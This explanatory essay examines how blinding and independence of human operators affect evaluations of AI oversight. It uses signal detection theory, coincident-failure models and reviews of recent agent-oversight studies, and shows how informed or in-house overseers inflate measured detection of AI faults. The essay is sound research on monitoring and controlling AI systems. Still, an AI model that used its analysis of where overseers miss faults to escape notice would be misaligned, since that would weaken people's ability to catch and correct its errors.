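# Operator independence and blinding in evaluations of human oversight of AI

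## What an oversight evaluation tests, and what its operators may know

A radiologist who corrects an AI tool's reading of a head scan is exercising human oversight, and so is a programmer who checks a coding agent's work before accepting it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary to sufficiently reduce the risks of its use. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so having a person in front of a screen is not enough to make oversight effective.

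Organisations rely heavily on human oversight, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps on its own) and found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). One reason is that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that testing before deployment therefore leaves gaps, and that somebody has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs.

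It is hard to learn from ordinary operation whether a human overseer would catch a failure. Failures of a good system are rare, and when a person approves an output, often nobody knows whether the output was right. Evaluators therefore inject faults on purpose, so that they know the right answer, and mix in clean trials, which contain no fault, to count false alarms. Airport security has a well-known version, Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threat items to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and then tells the screener whether they caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends it as a way to keep people alert.

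Somebody has to know the answer to score the test, and that knowledge can reach the person being tested. If it does, a correct response no longer shows that the person found the answer themselves.

### The four steps of oversight

The operator is the person in the test whose job is to watch the AI system, judge its behaviour and intervene. To do this, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it (identify what is wrong and why, without being told), choose a response, and carry it out.

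Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which the overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. The second step differs slightly, because assessing risk means estimating how likely and how severe the harm is, while diagnosis means finding the cause. An operator can judge the danger well enough to halt a system without knowing what broke, so a claim about diagnosis needs separate evidence.

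Each step can fail separately. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the operator gathers cues until the evidence warrants action, and goes wrong if the cues are missing or if the operator overlooks or misreads them. Sometimes the screen does not show the cue. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. The later steps depend on factors such as authority, skill, and an intervention that works in the situation.

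An experiment with a coding agent shows that oversight can fail at different steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants a series of Python tasks. In some tasks the agent produced a silent defect, meaning code that passed the visible checks but was wrong. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects, but that count does not show why they missed the other 43 or how confident they were. Some participants ran only generic checks, others ran tests that produced no evidence of the fault, and others had the evidence but misinterpreted it. Most did not suspect a problem, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

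Two published lists of what to measure in oversight evaluations have no separate entry for diagnosis, or working out the cause of a problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, intervention quality, time, cognitive load and recovery. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where a working group proposed metrics including time to resolution and alignment with protocols. Evaluators who follow these lists can therefore easily claim that operators diagnosed a problem without having measured whether they did.

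### An invented example

The following case is invented, and it will serve throughout. A company runs an AI agent that decides customers' refund requests. To test its human oversight, evaluators feed the agent an outdated refund policy, under which customers may return goods for 60 days after purchase. The current policy allows 30. Two engineers who built the agent serve as operators, and they know what the evaluators changed. Each engineer faces ten trials. In every trial the agent, working from the old policy, proposes a decision, and the engineer presses one of four buttons:

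- approve, which lets the decision stand
- block, which stops that one decision
- roll back, which restores the agent's previous configuration
- escalate, which hands the case to a supervisor

The evaluators set these options and the right answer for each trial before the session. The engineers get all 20 right, and the evaluators report that operators "diagnosed and contained" every failure.

The result covers fewer of the four steps than that sentence implies. The engineers had nothing to notice or diagnose, because they knew of the fault before the first trial. They only had to choose one of four buttons and click it, and the software did the rest. "Contained" is a fair word if the buttons really stopped the wrong refunds, but "diagnosed" is wrong because nobody performed that step.

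### What an operator can know

An operator's knowledge of a test can range from none to complete, with several levels in between that each reveal a little more of the task.

| Level | The operator knows | In the refund test | What is left to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing of the test | This looks like an ordinary working day | All four steps |
| 2 | That tests occur | The company plants faults now and then, without saying when | All four steps, in a more watchful operator |
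| 3 | That a failure is present | Something is wrong with the agent today | Diagnosis, choice, execution |
| 4 | Its type | The agent has wrong information | The rest of the diagnosis, choice, execution |
| 5 | The exact fault | The agent has the old refund policy | Choice and execution |
| 6 | The expected response | The right answer in this trial is, say, "roll back" | Execution |

Operators at level 3 or above count as informed. The two engineers are at level 5, and would probably be at level 6 if they had also helped write the response procedure. Airport screeners under Threat Image Projection are at level 2, because they know from the feedback after each fictional item that tests occur.

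Operators can also reach a higher level of knowledge during a test without being told anything. If every trial contains a failure, as in the refund test, an attentive operator will suspect this after three or four trials. If the failure is always the same, an operator who diagnoses it correctly once can give the same answer in every later trial.

Feedback may have a similar effect. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the second three. The share of silent defects resolved rose from 10 of 36 before the feedback to 18 of 35 after it. The participants had learned that code that passes the checks can still be wrong, though the instructions had already warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They had also had more practice, and because every participant got the feedback, the study cannot separate the effect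 of knowledge from that of practice.

### Who else can be blinded

Blinding means keeping a particular person from knowing a particular fact about the test, so calling an evaluation "blinded" is incomplete without saying who did not know what. The operator is the obvious person to blind, but at least three other people can also bias the result.

Whoever runs the session talks to the operator, opens the screens and answers questions. If this person knows which trials contain a failure, a pause or a change of tone can give it away. The adjudicator scores the operator's response as right or wrong, and has little to decide when the operator chooses among four buttons and the answer key is fixed. But if operators describe the problem in their own words, and one writes that "the policy looks off", the adjudicator has to decide whether this is a diagnosis. An adjudicator who knows the fault, or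 knows and likes the engineer, may be generous. Even careful people disagree on such rulings. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two of the researchers independently coded a sample of the messages that participants wrote to the agent, and agreed on 75% of them.

The analyst comes last, and decides which trials to drop and how to count the awkward cases. Every study involves such decisions. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, recruited 44 people and analysed 36, leaving out a pilot group of six and two incomplete sessions. These are ordinary exclusions, and the paper reports them openly. Such choices are less trustworthy when the analyst knows which ones would improve the result.

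Evaluators can also blind operators to one another. The EDPS describes a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess the same case at the same time without knowing each other's decisions. It also suggests that auditors consider whether operators should record a first judgment before they see the system's output. This would blind operators to the output when they make that judgment, regardless of what they know about injected failures.

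### Blinding and independence

Independence, unlike blinding, concerns the operator's technical, managerial and financial separation from the people who built the system, not what the operator knows during the evaluation.

Software engineering has had a definition of independence for decades. Verification checks that a product matches its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) gives both tasks to people other than the developers. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published the current edition of its standard for this work, IEEE Std 1012, in August 2025 (IEEE 2025). NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains that IEEE defines independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, by a committee that reviewed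 the Space Shuttle's flight software, sets out what each parameter requires.

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers. They should have their own tools or run extra checks on any they share with the developers. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developer is responsible for the checking, and that the checking team decides what to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work, and which issues to act on. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the team's budget, so that nobody can end an unwelcome inquiry by diverting its funding.

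The refund engineers have none of the three kinds of independence. They built the agent, and they would normally share a manager and a budget with its other builders. Using colleagues from another department would only partly solve the problem. The National Academies committee calls that arrangement "internal", meaning that the checkers report to a different level of management but are still subject to the same corporate culture and peer pressure. Its example of full independence is the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory develops the software and another checks it. However, the Air Force told the committee that the farther a checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. Insiders also know the system already, which saves time and money.

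Separation on paper does not guarantee that two parties make different mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes this point about AI models that write and check software, and proposes a way to measure it. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a given kind of mistake in some situation, and t the chance that the checker then misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share of mistakes that escape both is

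E[bt] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to fail in the same situations as the builder. Suppose a builder errs in 10% of situations, and a checker misses 20% of errors planted by other people. If the two fail independently, 2% of situations end in an undetected error. If the true figure is 4%, the checker is missing 40% of the builder's own errors, twice the rate for planted ones. Ghanem calls this ratio, here 2, the coincident-failure ratio. His main claim, that AI models with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test, is still a hypothesis by his own account. The ratio also applies to people, and it shows a limit of injected failures that blinding does not remove. Failures injected by somebody else measure only how often an in-house operator misses other people's faults. The refund engineers were not tested on their own mistakes,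 which they might be the least likely to notice.

Blinding and independence can vary separately, so there are four combinations. The refund engineers are in-house and informed. Airport screeners are in-house, in the sense that they run the screening although they did not build it, and blinded, because they do not know which images contain a fictional item. The participants who faced silent defects were outside and blinded, because Dissanayake and colleagues recruited them for the study and did not tell them which tasks were faulty. The same study comes close to the remaining combination, outside and informed. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code failed the visible checks, and a comment on the failure pointed to the problem. Participants readily identified these faults, whereas they missed more than half of the silent defects. The difference cannot be attributed to knowledge alone, because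 the defects also differed and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and a result that lacks any of them can mislead. Internal validity is the degree to which a result is due to the cause the evaluators propose rather than to something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, systems and settings.

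An informed operator mainly threatens construct validity, because a score labelled "diagnosis" then measures something else. The operator's knowledge can also threaten internal validity. For example, if a company compares two dashboards using the same operators and faults, and always tests the new dashboard second, any improvement could come from the operators' memory of the faults or from the dashboard. An unblinded session leader, adjudicator or analyst mainly threatens internal validity, because a hint, a lenient score or a selective exclusion of data could have produced the result.

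In-house operators mainly threaten external validity. The people who will watch the refund agent next year may never have read its code, so the success of two of its builders is little evidence of how well they would do. Weak managerial or financial independence is more a threat to internal validity, because an operator or adjudicator whose manager wants a good result has a reason to produce one. The choice of fault also limits external validity, whoever the operators are. All 20 refund trials used the same outdated policy, and an agent that misreads the current policy or pays the same customer twice may look different on the operator's screen.

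## Why knowledge and prior involvement change the measurement

The refund engineers scored 20 out of 20 on a fault they already knew about. How much lower an operator would score without that knowledge depends on how hard the fault is to find, how often the operator expects faults, and whether the operator shares the blind spots of the people who built the system. There is a simple model for each of these influences. Numbers below without a cited source are invented to illustrate how the mechanisms work and do not estimate the size of any real effect.

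### Success as a chain of steps

For an operator who knows nothing of the test, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the four steps:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(diagnose, given notice) × P(choose well, given diagnosis) × P(carry out, given a good choice)

Suppose an operator notices that something is wrong in 40% of trials, and in half of those works out that the agent is using an old refund policy. After a correct diagnosis, the operator chooses the right response 90% of the time and carries it out successfully in 95% of those cases. The operator then succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 17.1% of trials. If the evaluators tell the same operator which policy the agent is using, the first two probabilities become 1, and the success rate for the same fault rises fivefold to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

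Partial knowledge gives scores in between:

| What the operator knows | Steps still to be done | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the test | Notice, diagnose, choose, carry out | 17% |
| That a failure is present | Diagnose, choose, carry out | 43% |
| The exact fault | Choose, carry out | 86% |
| The expected response | Carry out | 95% |

Evaluators cannot calculate the 17% from the 86% alone. They would also need the probabilities of noticing and diagnosing the fault, which informed trials do not measure. Operators who succeed in 86% of informed trials would succeed in 77% of uninformed trials if they noticed the fault 95% of the time and then diagnosed it 95% of the time, but in only 2% if those rates were 10% and 20%. Running a thousand informed trials instead of 20 would give a more precise estimate of the 86%, but the uninformed success rate could still be anywhere between 2% and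 77%, or outside that range.

The informed score is usually a reasonable ceiling, because knowing the answer shouldn't make anyone do worse, but treating it as one assumes that people who were told the diagnosis choose as well as people who reached it themselves. An operator who traced a wrong refund back to the old policy has looked at purchase dates, and may have a better idea of which customers the error affects. People also tend to diagnose the easier faults, and the right response to an easy fault may be easier to see. So the probabilities of the later steps can differ between informed and uninformed trials, in either direction. The product also leaves out operators who choose the right response without any diagnosis, and how often that happens depends on the options they have.

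By the same arithmetic, testing only informed operators can mislead a company about what to improve. Suppose a clearer response procedure raises the probability of choosing well from 90% to 100%. The informed score rises from 86% to 95%, while the uninformed score rises only from 17% to 19%. Suppose instead that a better dashboard doubles the probability of noticing, from 40% to 80%. The uninformed score doubles to 34%, while the informed score stays at 86%. The company would adopt the procedure and reject the dashboard because it would see no gain from the dashboard in its tests.

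An informed test is useful for measuring how well a person responds to a fault they have been told about. Gaube and colleagues distinguish ways in which oversight can reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over once the AI system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the person has to identify the inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The informed score would be close to the figure the refund company needs if a reliable alarm named the fault to the operator, but without such an alarm the test measures performance in a situation the company's operators will not face.

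### How expectations change detection

Whether an operator reacts to a suspicious decision depends partly on how often they expect to find something wrong, but the chain treats noticing as a fixed 40%. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say that one of them is present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the theory's usual definitions.

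In every trial, the operator forms an impression of how suspicious the agent's decision looks. Faulty decisions look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the ranges overlap. A correct refund on an unusual order can look odd, and a faulty refund granted under the old policy can look routine. The operator intervenes when the suspicion exceeds a level called the criterion. Intervening in a trial with a failure is a hit, and intervening in a clean trial is a false alarm.

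Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between an operator's average suspicion of faulty decisions and of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the operator cannot tell them apart. The criterion is how much suspicion an operator needs before acting, and it can differ between operators with the same d′. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with d′ = 2 in which a low criterion produces 93% hits and 31% false alarms. With the same d′, a criterion halfway between the two averages would give 84% hits and 16% false alarms. The operator with the low criterion catches more faults but is no better at telling them from sound decisions.

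The distinction affects which remedy will work. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion for calling an item faulty has changed and not because they see less well. Better magnifying glasses would not correct a changed criterion.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common failures are and what each kind of error costs. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of decisions by animals, gives the rule for maximising reward: scale each distribution by how often its category occurs and by the reward for a correct answer, and put the criterion where the two scaled curves cross. For an operator who wants to minimise the cost of errors, the scaling uses the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm.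 If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1, and suspicion averages 0 for sound decisions and d′ for faulty ones, the curves cross at

criterion = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,

where

β = (share of clean trials × cost of a false alarm) / (share of trials with a failure × cost of a miss).

β is the strength of evidence an ideal observer requires before intervening. At β = 1, the observer intervenes when a faulty decision is more likely than a sound one to produce the impression they have. At β = 49, a faulty decision must be 49 times as likely as a sound one to produce it.

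Suppose an ideal observer has d′ = 1.5 and regards misses and false alarms as equally bad. If half the trials contain a failure, β is 1 and the criterion is 0.75, which gives 77% hits and 23% false alarms. If 2% of trials contain a failure, clean trials outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so β is 49 and the criterion rises to 3.34. Hits fall to about 3% and false alarms to 0.04%, although the observer's ability to tell faulty trials from clean ones is unchanged.

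On these assumptions, a hit rate of 3% is the best available policy, even though it looks like negligence. In 1,000 trials with 20 failures, this observer makes about 20 errors, nearly all of them misses. An observer who kept the lower criterion would catch 15 or 16 of the failures but also stop about 222 sound decisions, making about 227 errors in total. Someone who approved everything without looking would make 20 errors and be right 98% of the time, so the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of oversight when failures are rare.

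Equal costs are seldom realistic, since letting a wrong decision through often does more harm than stopping a right one. Making misses costlier moves the criterion back down:

| Share of trials with a failure | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 2% | 1 | 3.34 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.81 | 38% | 3.5% |
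| 2% | 49 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |

A miss has to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm to offset the rarity of failures. Controlled experiments on the frequency of failures test whether people shift their criterion as far as an ideal observer would.

Knowing that a session is a test can change both how often an operator expects failures and how much each kind of error matters. The operator assumes that the evaluators have put something there to find, and so expects far more than 2% of trials to contain a failure. A false alarm in a test delays no real customer, while a miss may go on the operator's record. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, complain that research has mostly studied ambiguous signals and variable payoffs in isolation, although a clinician deciding on a biopsy faces both. An operator in a test also faces both,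 and the higher expected failure rate and the changed payoffs both favour intervening. The same operator could therefore have a hit rate of 77% in the test and 3% in ordinary work, without any loss of skill or effort.

This distortion is easier to correct than the one in the chain, provided that the test includes clean trials. The evaluators can compute sensitivity from the two rates as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

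where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. With 77% and 23% this gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. They can then put the real frequency of failures and the real costs into the formula for the criterion and predict the hit rate at work. The refund evaluators could not do this even with blinded engineers, because all their trials contained a failure and they had no false-alarm rate. An operator who presses "roll back" every time gets a perfect hit rate in such a test, whatever their sensitivity.

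The correction assumes that d′ is independent of the criterion, but Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this holds only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. They consider equal standard deviations particularly doubtful. Evaluators cannot check these assumptions from yes-or-no answers. They would need operators to rate how sure they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 6, so that each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion. Small tests are another problem because the formula gives an infinite d′ to an operator with no false alarms in ten clean trials. Predictions far from the tested conditions would also depend heavily on the exact shape of the distributions.

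More specific knowledge also raises sensitivity. An operator who has heard that the agent may be using an old policy will compare each purchase date with the current rules, and a decision that would have looked routine will look wrong. If this doubles d′ from 1.5 to 3, failures occur in 2% of trials, and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the ideal observer's hit rate rises from 3% to 58%. Correcting for the criterion would not remove this advantage, because an operator who has been told what to look for is better able to tell faulty decisions from sound ones.

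At the extreme, an operator who is certain that every trial contains a failure will report one every time, regardless of the evidence. In signal-detection terms, the share of clean trials in β is zero, so the criterion drops below any possible level of suspicion and the hit rate is 100% at any sensitivity. This is equivalent to setting P(notice) to 1.

A company can make use of the shift in criterion by regularly planting faults in everyday work. Operators then meet failures more often, and on this model they should intervene more readily against real ones too. The hit rate on planted faults reflects the criterion operators use at work until the company ends the programme or operators learn to recognise planted faults by some irrelevant feature.

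### Shared blind spots

Blinding an in-house operator solves the problems of the chain and the criterion, but the operator still helped build the system. The formula for errors that escape both a builder and a checker, E[bt] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t), comes from work on redundant software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. They calculated its benefits on the assumption that separately written versions would fail independently.

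Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined what this assumption requires. They imagined a large population of programmers, and for each possible input x they let θ(x) stand for the proportion whose program would fail on it. If a company picks two programmers at random, the probability that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

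E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the failures were independent, the probability of both occurring would be only E[θ]². The variance of θ is zero only if every input that can occur in practice is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compare the situation to tossing two coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin influences the other, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they are tossed under the same condition.

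The difference is small for coins and can be very large for reliable programs. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which a typical version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and a few inputs are much harder than the rest. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would make failure more than 100,000 times rarer. With the uneven difficulty, the vote makes failure about 100 times rarer, and it takes 17 versions instead of five to bring failures below one in a billion. Nobody had measured how difficulty was distributed, so these figures show only what effect shared difficulty could have in a given system.

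Ghanem uses the same reasoning for a builder and a checker, who have different tasks and therefore different probabilities of failure. If the two fail independently within a given situation x, the probability that the builder makes an error and the checker misses it is b(x) × t(x). The average over all situations is E[bt], which by the definition of covariance equals E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). The covariance replaces Eckhardt and Lee's variance, and it is never negative if b and t both rise with some common difficulty.

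Suppose half of all situations are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder makes an error | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Checker misses an error that is present | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Error escapes both | 0.2% | 12.6% | 6.4% |

If the builder's errors and the checker's misses were independent, 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of situations would end in an escaped error. The true figure is 6.4%, which gives a covariance of 2.4 percentage points and a coincident-failure ratio of 6.4 / 4 = 1.6. The figure is higher because nine in ten of the builder's errors fall in hard situations, where the checker also performs worst. The checker therefore misses 64% of the builder's errors, but would miss 40% of errors that someone else had spread evenly over easy and hard situations.

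The even spread matters because evaluators who inject faults tend to choose ones that are easy to think of and set up. If all of those faults lie in easy situations, the checker misses only 10% of them, and the evaluators will believe that oversight stops 90% of errors when it stops little more than a third of those the builder makes.

To estimate the ratio, Ghanem proposes a set of cases with flaws, some from the builder and some from an independent source, along with matched cases without flaws. He recommends estimating it separately for each class of fault, because a checker may be independent of the builder in one class but not in another. A precise estimate needs a fair number of cases. If a checker missed 32 of 50 flaws made by the builder and 20 of 50 planted by others, the ratio would be 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.4. A representative sample of the builder's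 own flaws is also hard to assemble, because it excludes any that nobody has found yet.

Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, and its builders are AI models. Applying Eckhardt and Lee's model to an engineer who reviews their own system is an extension. The model assumes two programmers drawn at random, so that in any given situation one person's failure is independent of the other's. That assumption is doubtful when the builder and the reviewer are the same person. An engineer who gave the agent a 60-day return period because they mistakenly believe that is the rule will also approve every refund that follows it. The same belief causes both the error and the failure to catch it, and the difficulty of the situation does not capture that cause. In the example above, an engineer who missed all their own errors would let through 10% instead of 6.4%, and the ratio would be 2.5.

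Reviewers can also lose their independence during a review. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, even if they had nothing to do with building it. He predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the verdict before recording their own judgment than when they see it afterwards. An outside operator who first reads the builders' explanation of how the agent works could lose some independence in a similar way.

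### Evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known experiment on shared errors. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

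Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 130 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that these programs failed independently.

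Some of the faults show how people who have no contact can make the same mistake. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but false on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom cannot explain these faults. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

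Knight and Leveson offer more than one explanation. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults first, leaving the faults that programmers share. This second explanation would matter a great deal for oversight, because an operator usually encounters a system after its builders have tested it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this effect as a trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

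Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment used only one application, that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and that most of the students had little professional experience. The experiment also compared builders with other builders, so it did not measure how often a checker misses a builder's errors. It does establish that having different people work separately is not enough to make their failures independent. An outside operator may therefore share some of the builders' blind spots, and a builder acting as operator would probably share at least as many.

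AI coding agents seem to behave similarly. Ghanem describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five agents, using 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same launch program. The versions again shared many failures, concentrated where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Diversity still helped, since a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The work had not been peer reviewed when Ghanem cited it.

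### What builders may do better

Builders can still be good operators, because they know how the parts of the system fit together, where its settings are stored and what its logs look like when it is working normally. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues include developers in oversight, suggesting that they might monitor technical functions against benchmarks while subject experts judge the outputs. When a fault is technical, an outsider may see that something is wrong but not know where to look.

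A difference in knowledge can even push the coincident-failure ratio below 1. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's model, with showing that deliberately different methods can do better than independence. In the example with easy and hard situations, a checker with the opposite strengths would miss 70% of errors in the easy half and 10% in the hard half. This checker is no better on average than the first, but only 1.6% of situations end in an escaped error, and the ratio is 0.4. An accountant who watches the refund agent might be such a checker for an engineer who finds the return rules confusing, and the engineer might be the right person to check the accountant's settings.

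When Knight and Leveson asked programmers to estimate the reliability of their own programs, most of the programs turned out to be more reliable than estimated. This is evidence against the concern that builders trust their system too much, which would raise their criterion and lower their hit rate. However, the programmers were students judging small programs in general terms, and a person can underestimate a program's overall reliability and still miss a particular mistake in it.

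Whether a blinded builder does better than a blinded outsider therefore depends on which faults occur. In the chain described earlier, suppose the outsider succeeds in 17% of trials for every kind of fault. For faults unrelated to the builder's misconceptions, the builder notices as many as the outsider but diagnoses 80% of those noticed instead of 50%, and so succeeds in 27% of trials. For faults that come from the builder's misconceptions, the builder notices only 10%, diagnoses half of those, and succeeds in 4% of trials. With these numbers, the builder is the better operator if fewer than about 44% of real faults come from their own misconceptions.

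A test that uses other people's faults will not normally show whether a company is above or below that threshold. The builder would score about 27% and the outsider 17%, even at a company where most of the real failures were the builder's own mistakes.

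## Studies of AI oversight: who the operators were and what each study can show

In recent studies of AI oversight, the operator has ranged from simulation software to the system's own author to a volunteer who had never seen the system before. Most of these studies were designed to test a tool or a way of working, and they usually acknowledge how the choice of operator limits their findings. That choice largely determines whether a good result is evidence that somebody would find an unknown failure.

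### Simulated oversight

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a software layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The layer checks whether each proposed action is allowed, monitors the action while it runs, manages recovery if something goes wrong, and lets a human take over. In 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during an action, the layer reduced the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. Recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time.

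These figures describe the software, and simulation is a sensible way to get them. Evaluators can run a thousand trials without tiring people or damaging robots, and they know exactly which actions were unauthorised. A simulation can also show that an approval gate holds a risky action until an answer arrives and then applies that answer. But this tests only execution, the last of the four steps of oversight, and a gate that works perfectly will still carry out a wrong approval. The evaluators also decide how the simulated answers are generated, so those answers are not evidence of what a person would have noticed or decided.

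A human override would matter most in the 22.2% of cases where the robot continued unsafely despite the software. A person may also find those cases hard, especially if they rely on the same sensor readings. If so, the person and the software would tend to fail together, like the builder and checker in Ghanem's formula, and the software's success rate would be weak evidence of how much a human adds.

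### Authors who operate their own systems

Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, describes an eight-phase method for developing software with AI. An AI model drafts a design and then criticises it from up to 19 angles, called lenses. The model may not enter the next phase until a separate program confirms that it has met the criteria. Moreira tried the method on 12 projects, acting as the operator, mainly to find out whether any of the lenses were redundant. Every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found, so none were redundant. The average overlap was 11%.

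Moreira calls the author's role as operator "incompatible with blinding" but defends it on the grounds that the program enforcing the method had to be tested first. The 12 projects also served as that test, and the operator had to know what the program was supposed to do in order to tell a legitimate refusal from a malfunction. In four of the 12 projects, a component failed to record test results as it should have. Moreira discarded seven other projects, mostly because a bug had been found and the remaining projects had to run on the corrected version. The work produced a list of 14 changes to the program. An outsider following a script might have mistaken some of these malfunctions for features of the method.

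This is a good reason for an author to run the first trials. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise changed their interface and tasks in response to their pilot group. But the first trials are still not evidence about operators, and Moreira does not claim that they are. No independent operator has used the method, and nobody has assessed its results without knowing how they were produced.

Moreira blinded the judgement of whether two findings describe the same defect, which affects the count of defects that only one lens found. Three evaluators repeated this judgement without knowing which lens had produced each finding. When Moreira merged every pair that any evaluator considered identical, the number of distinct defects fell from 1,029 to 668, but every lens still had some that no other lens found. At least two of the evaluators appear to have been versions of the same AI model, which makes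 them less independent of each other. The blinding still helps protect the finding about the lenses from an author who wants them to look distinct, but it doesn't show whether a human operator would catch a failure.

The study's evidence about its operator is incidental. In eight projects the operator ran the finished software and judged the results, in three the operator judged results that the AI had produced, and in one the operator approved the work without running it. Four defects surfaced in that project after the approval. A single project is not enough for a comparison, but it illustrates that a recorded approval may have involved no checking.

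The other accident shows that an author who knows a system well can still miss its faults. Four times, the finished software broke a commitment made during design. One program, for example, was supposed to process its input bit by bit, but its memory use grew with the size of the input. All four problems were found by luck, one of them through a timer in an unrelated test. The operator had designed the method and followed each project from the start, but that familiarity was not enough to find these faults by looking for them, whereas knowing about a particular fault in advance guarantees detecting it.

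Because of the study's weakness, Moreira predicts that the method's apparent benefit will be smaller when independent operators measure it than when the author does. This prediction has not yet been tested. If it proves right, the reason could be that independent operators have less practice with the method, less of a stake in its success, or both. Better training would fix the lack of practice, but the difference in stake would mean that the author's results had been inflated. A fair test would therefore need operators who have learned the method thoroughly but have nothing to gain from a good result.

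*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) reports on a system that organises the work of coding agents across six projects. One person designed, runs and evaluated the system. Hua lists this as a threat to the study's validity because it could bias the evaluator towards the results they expect. Hua blinded none of the comparisons.

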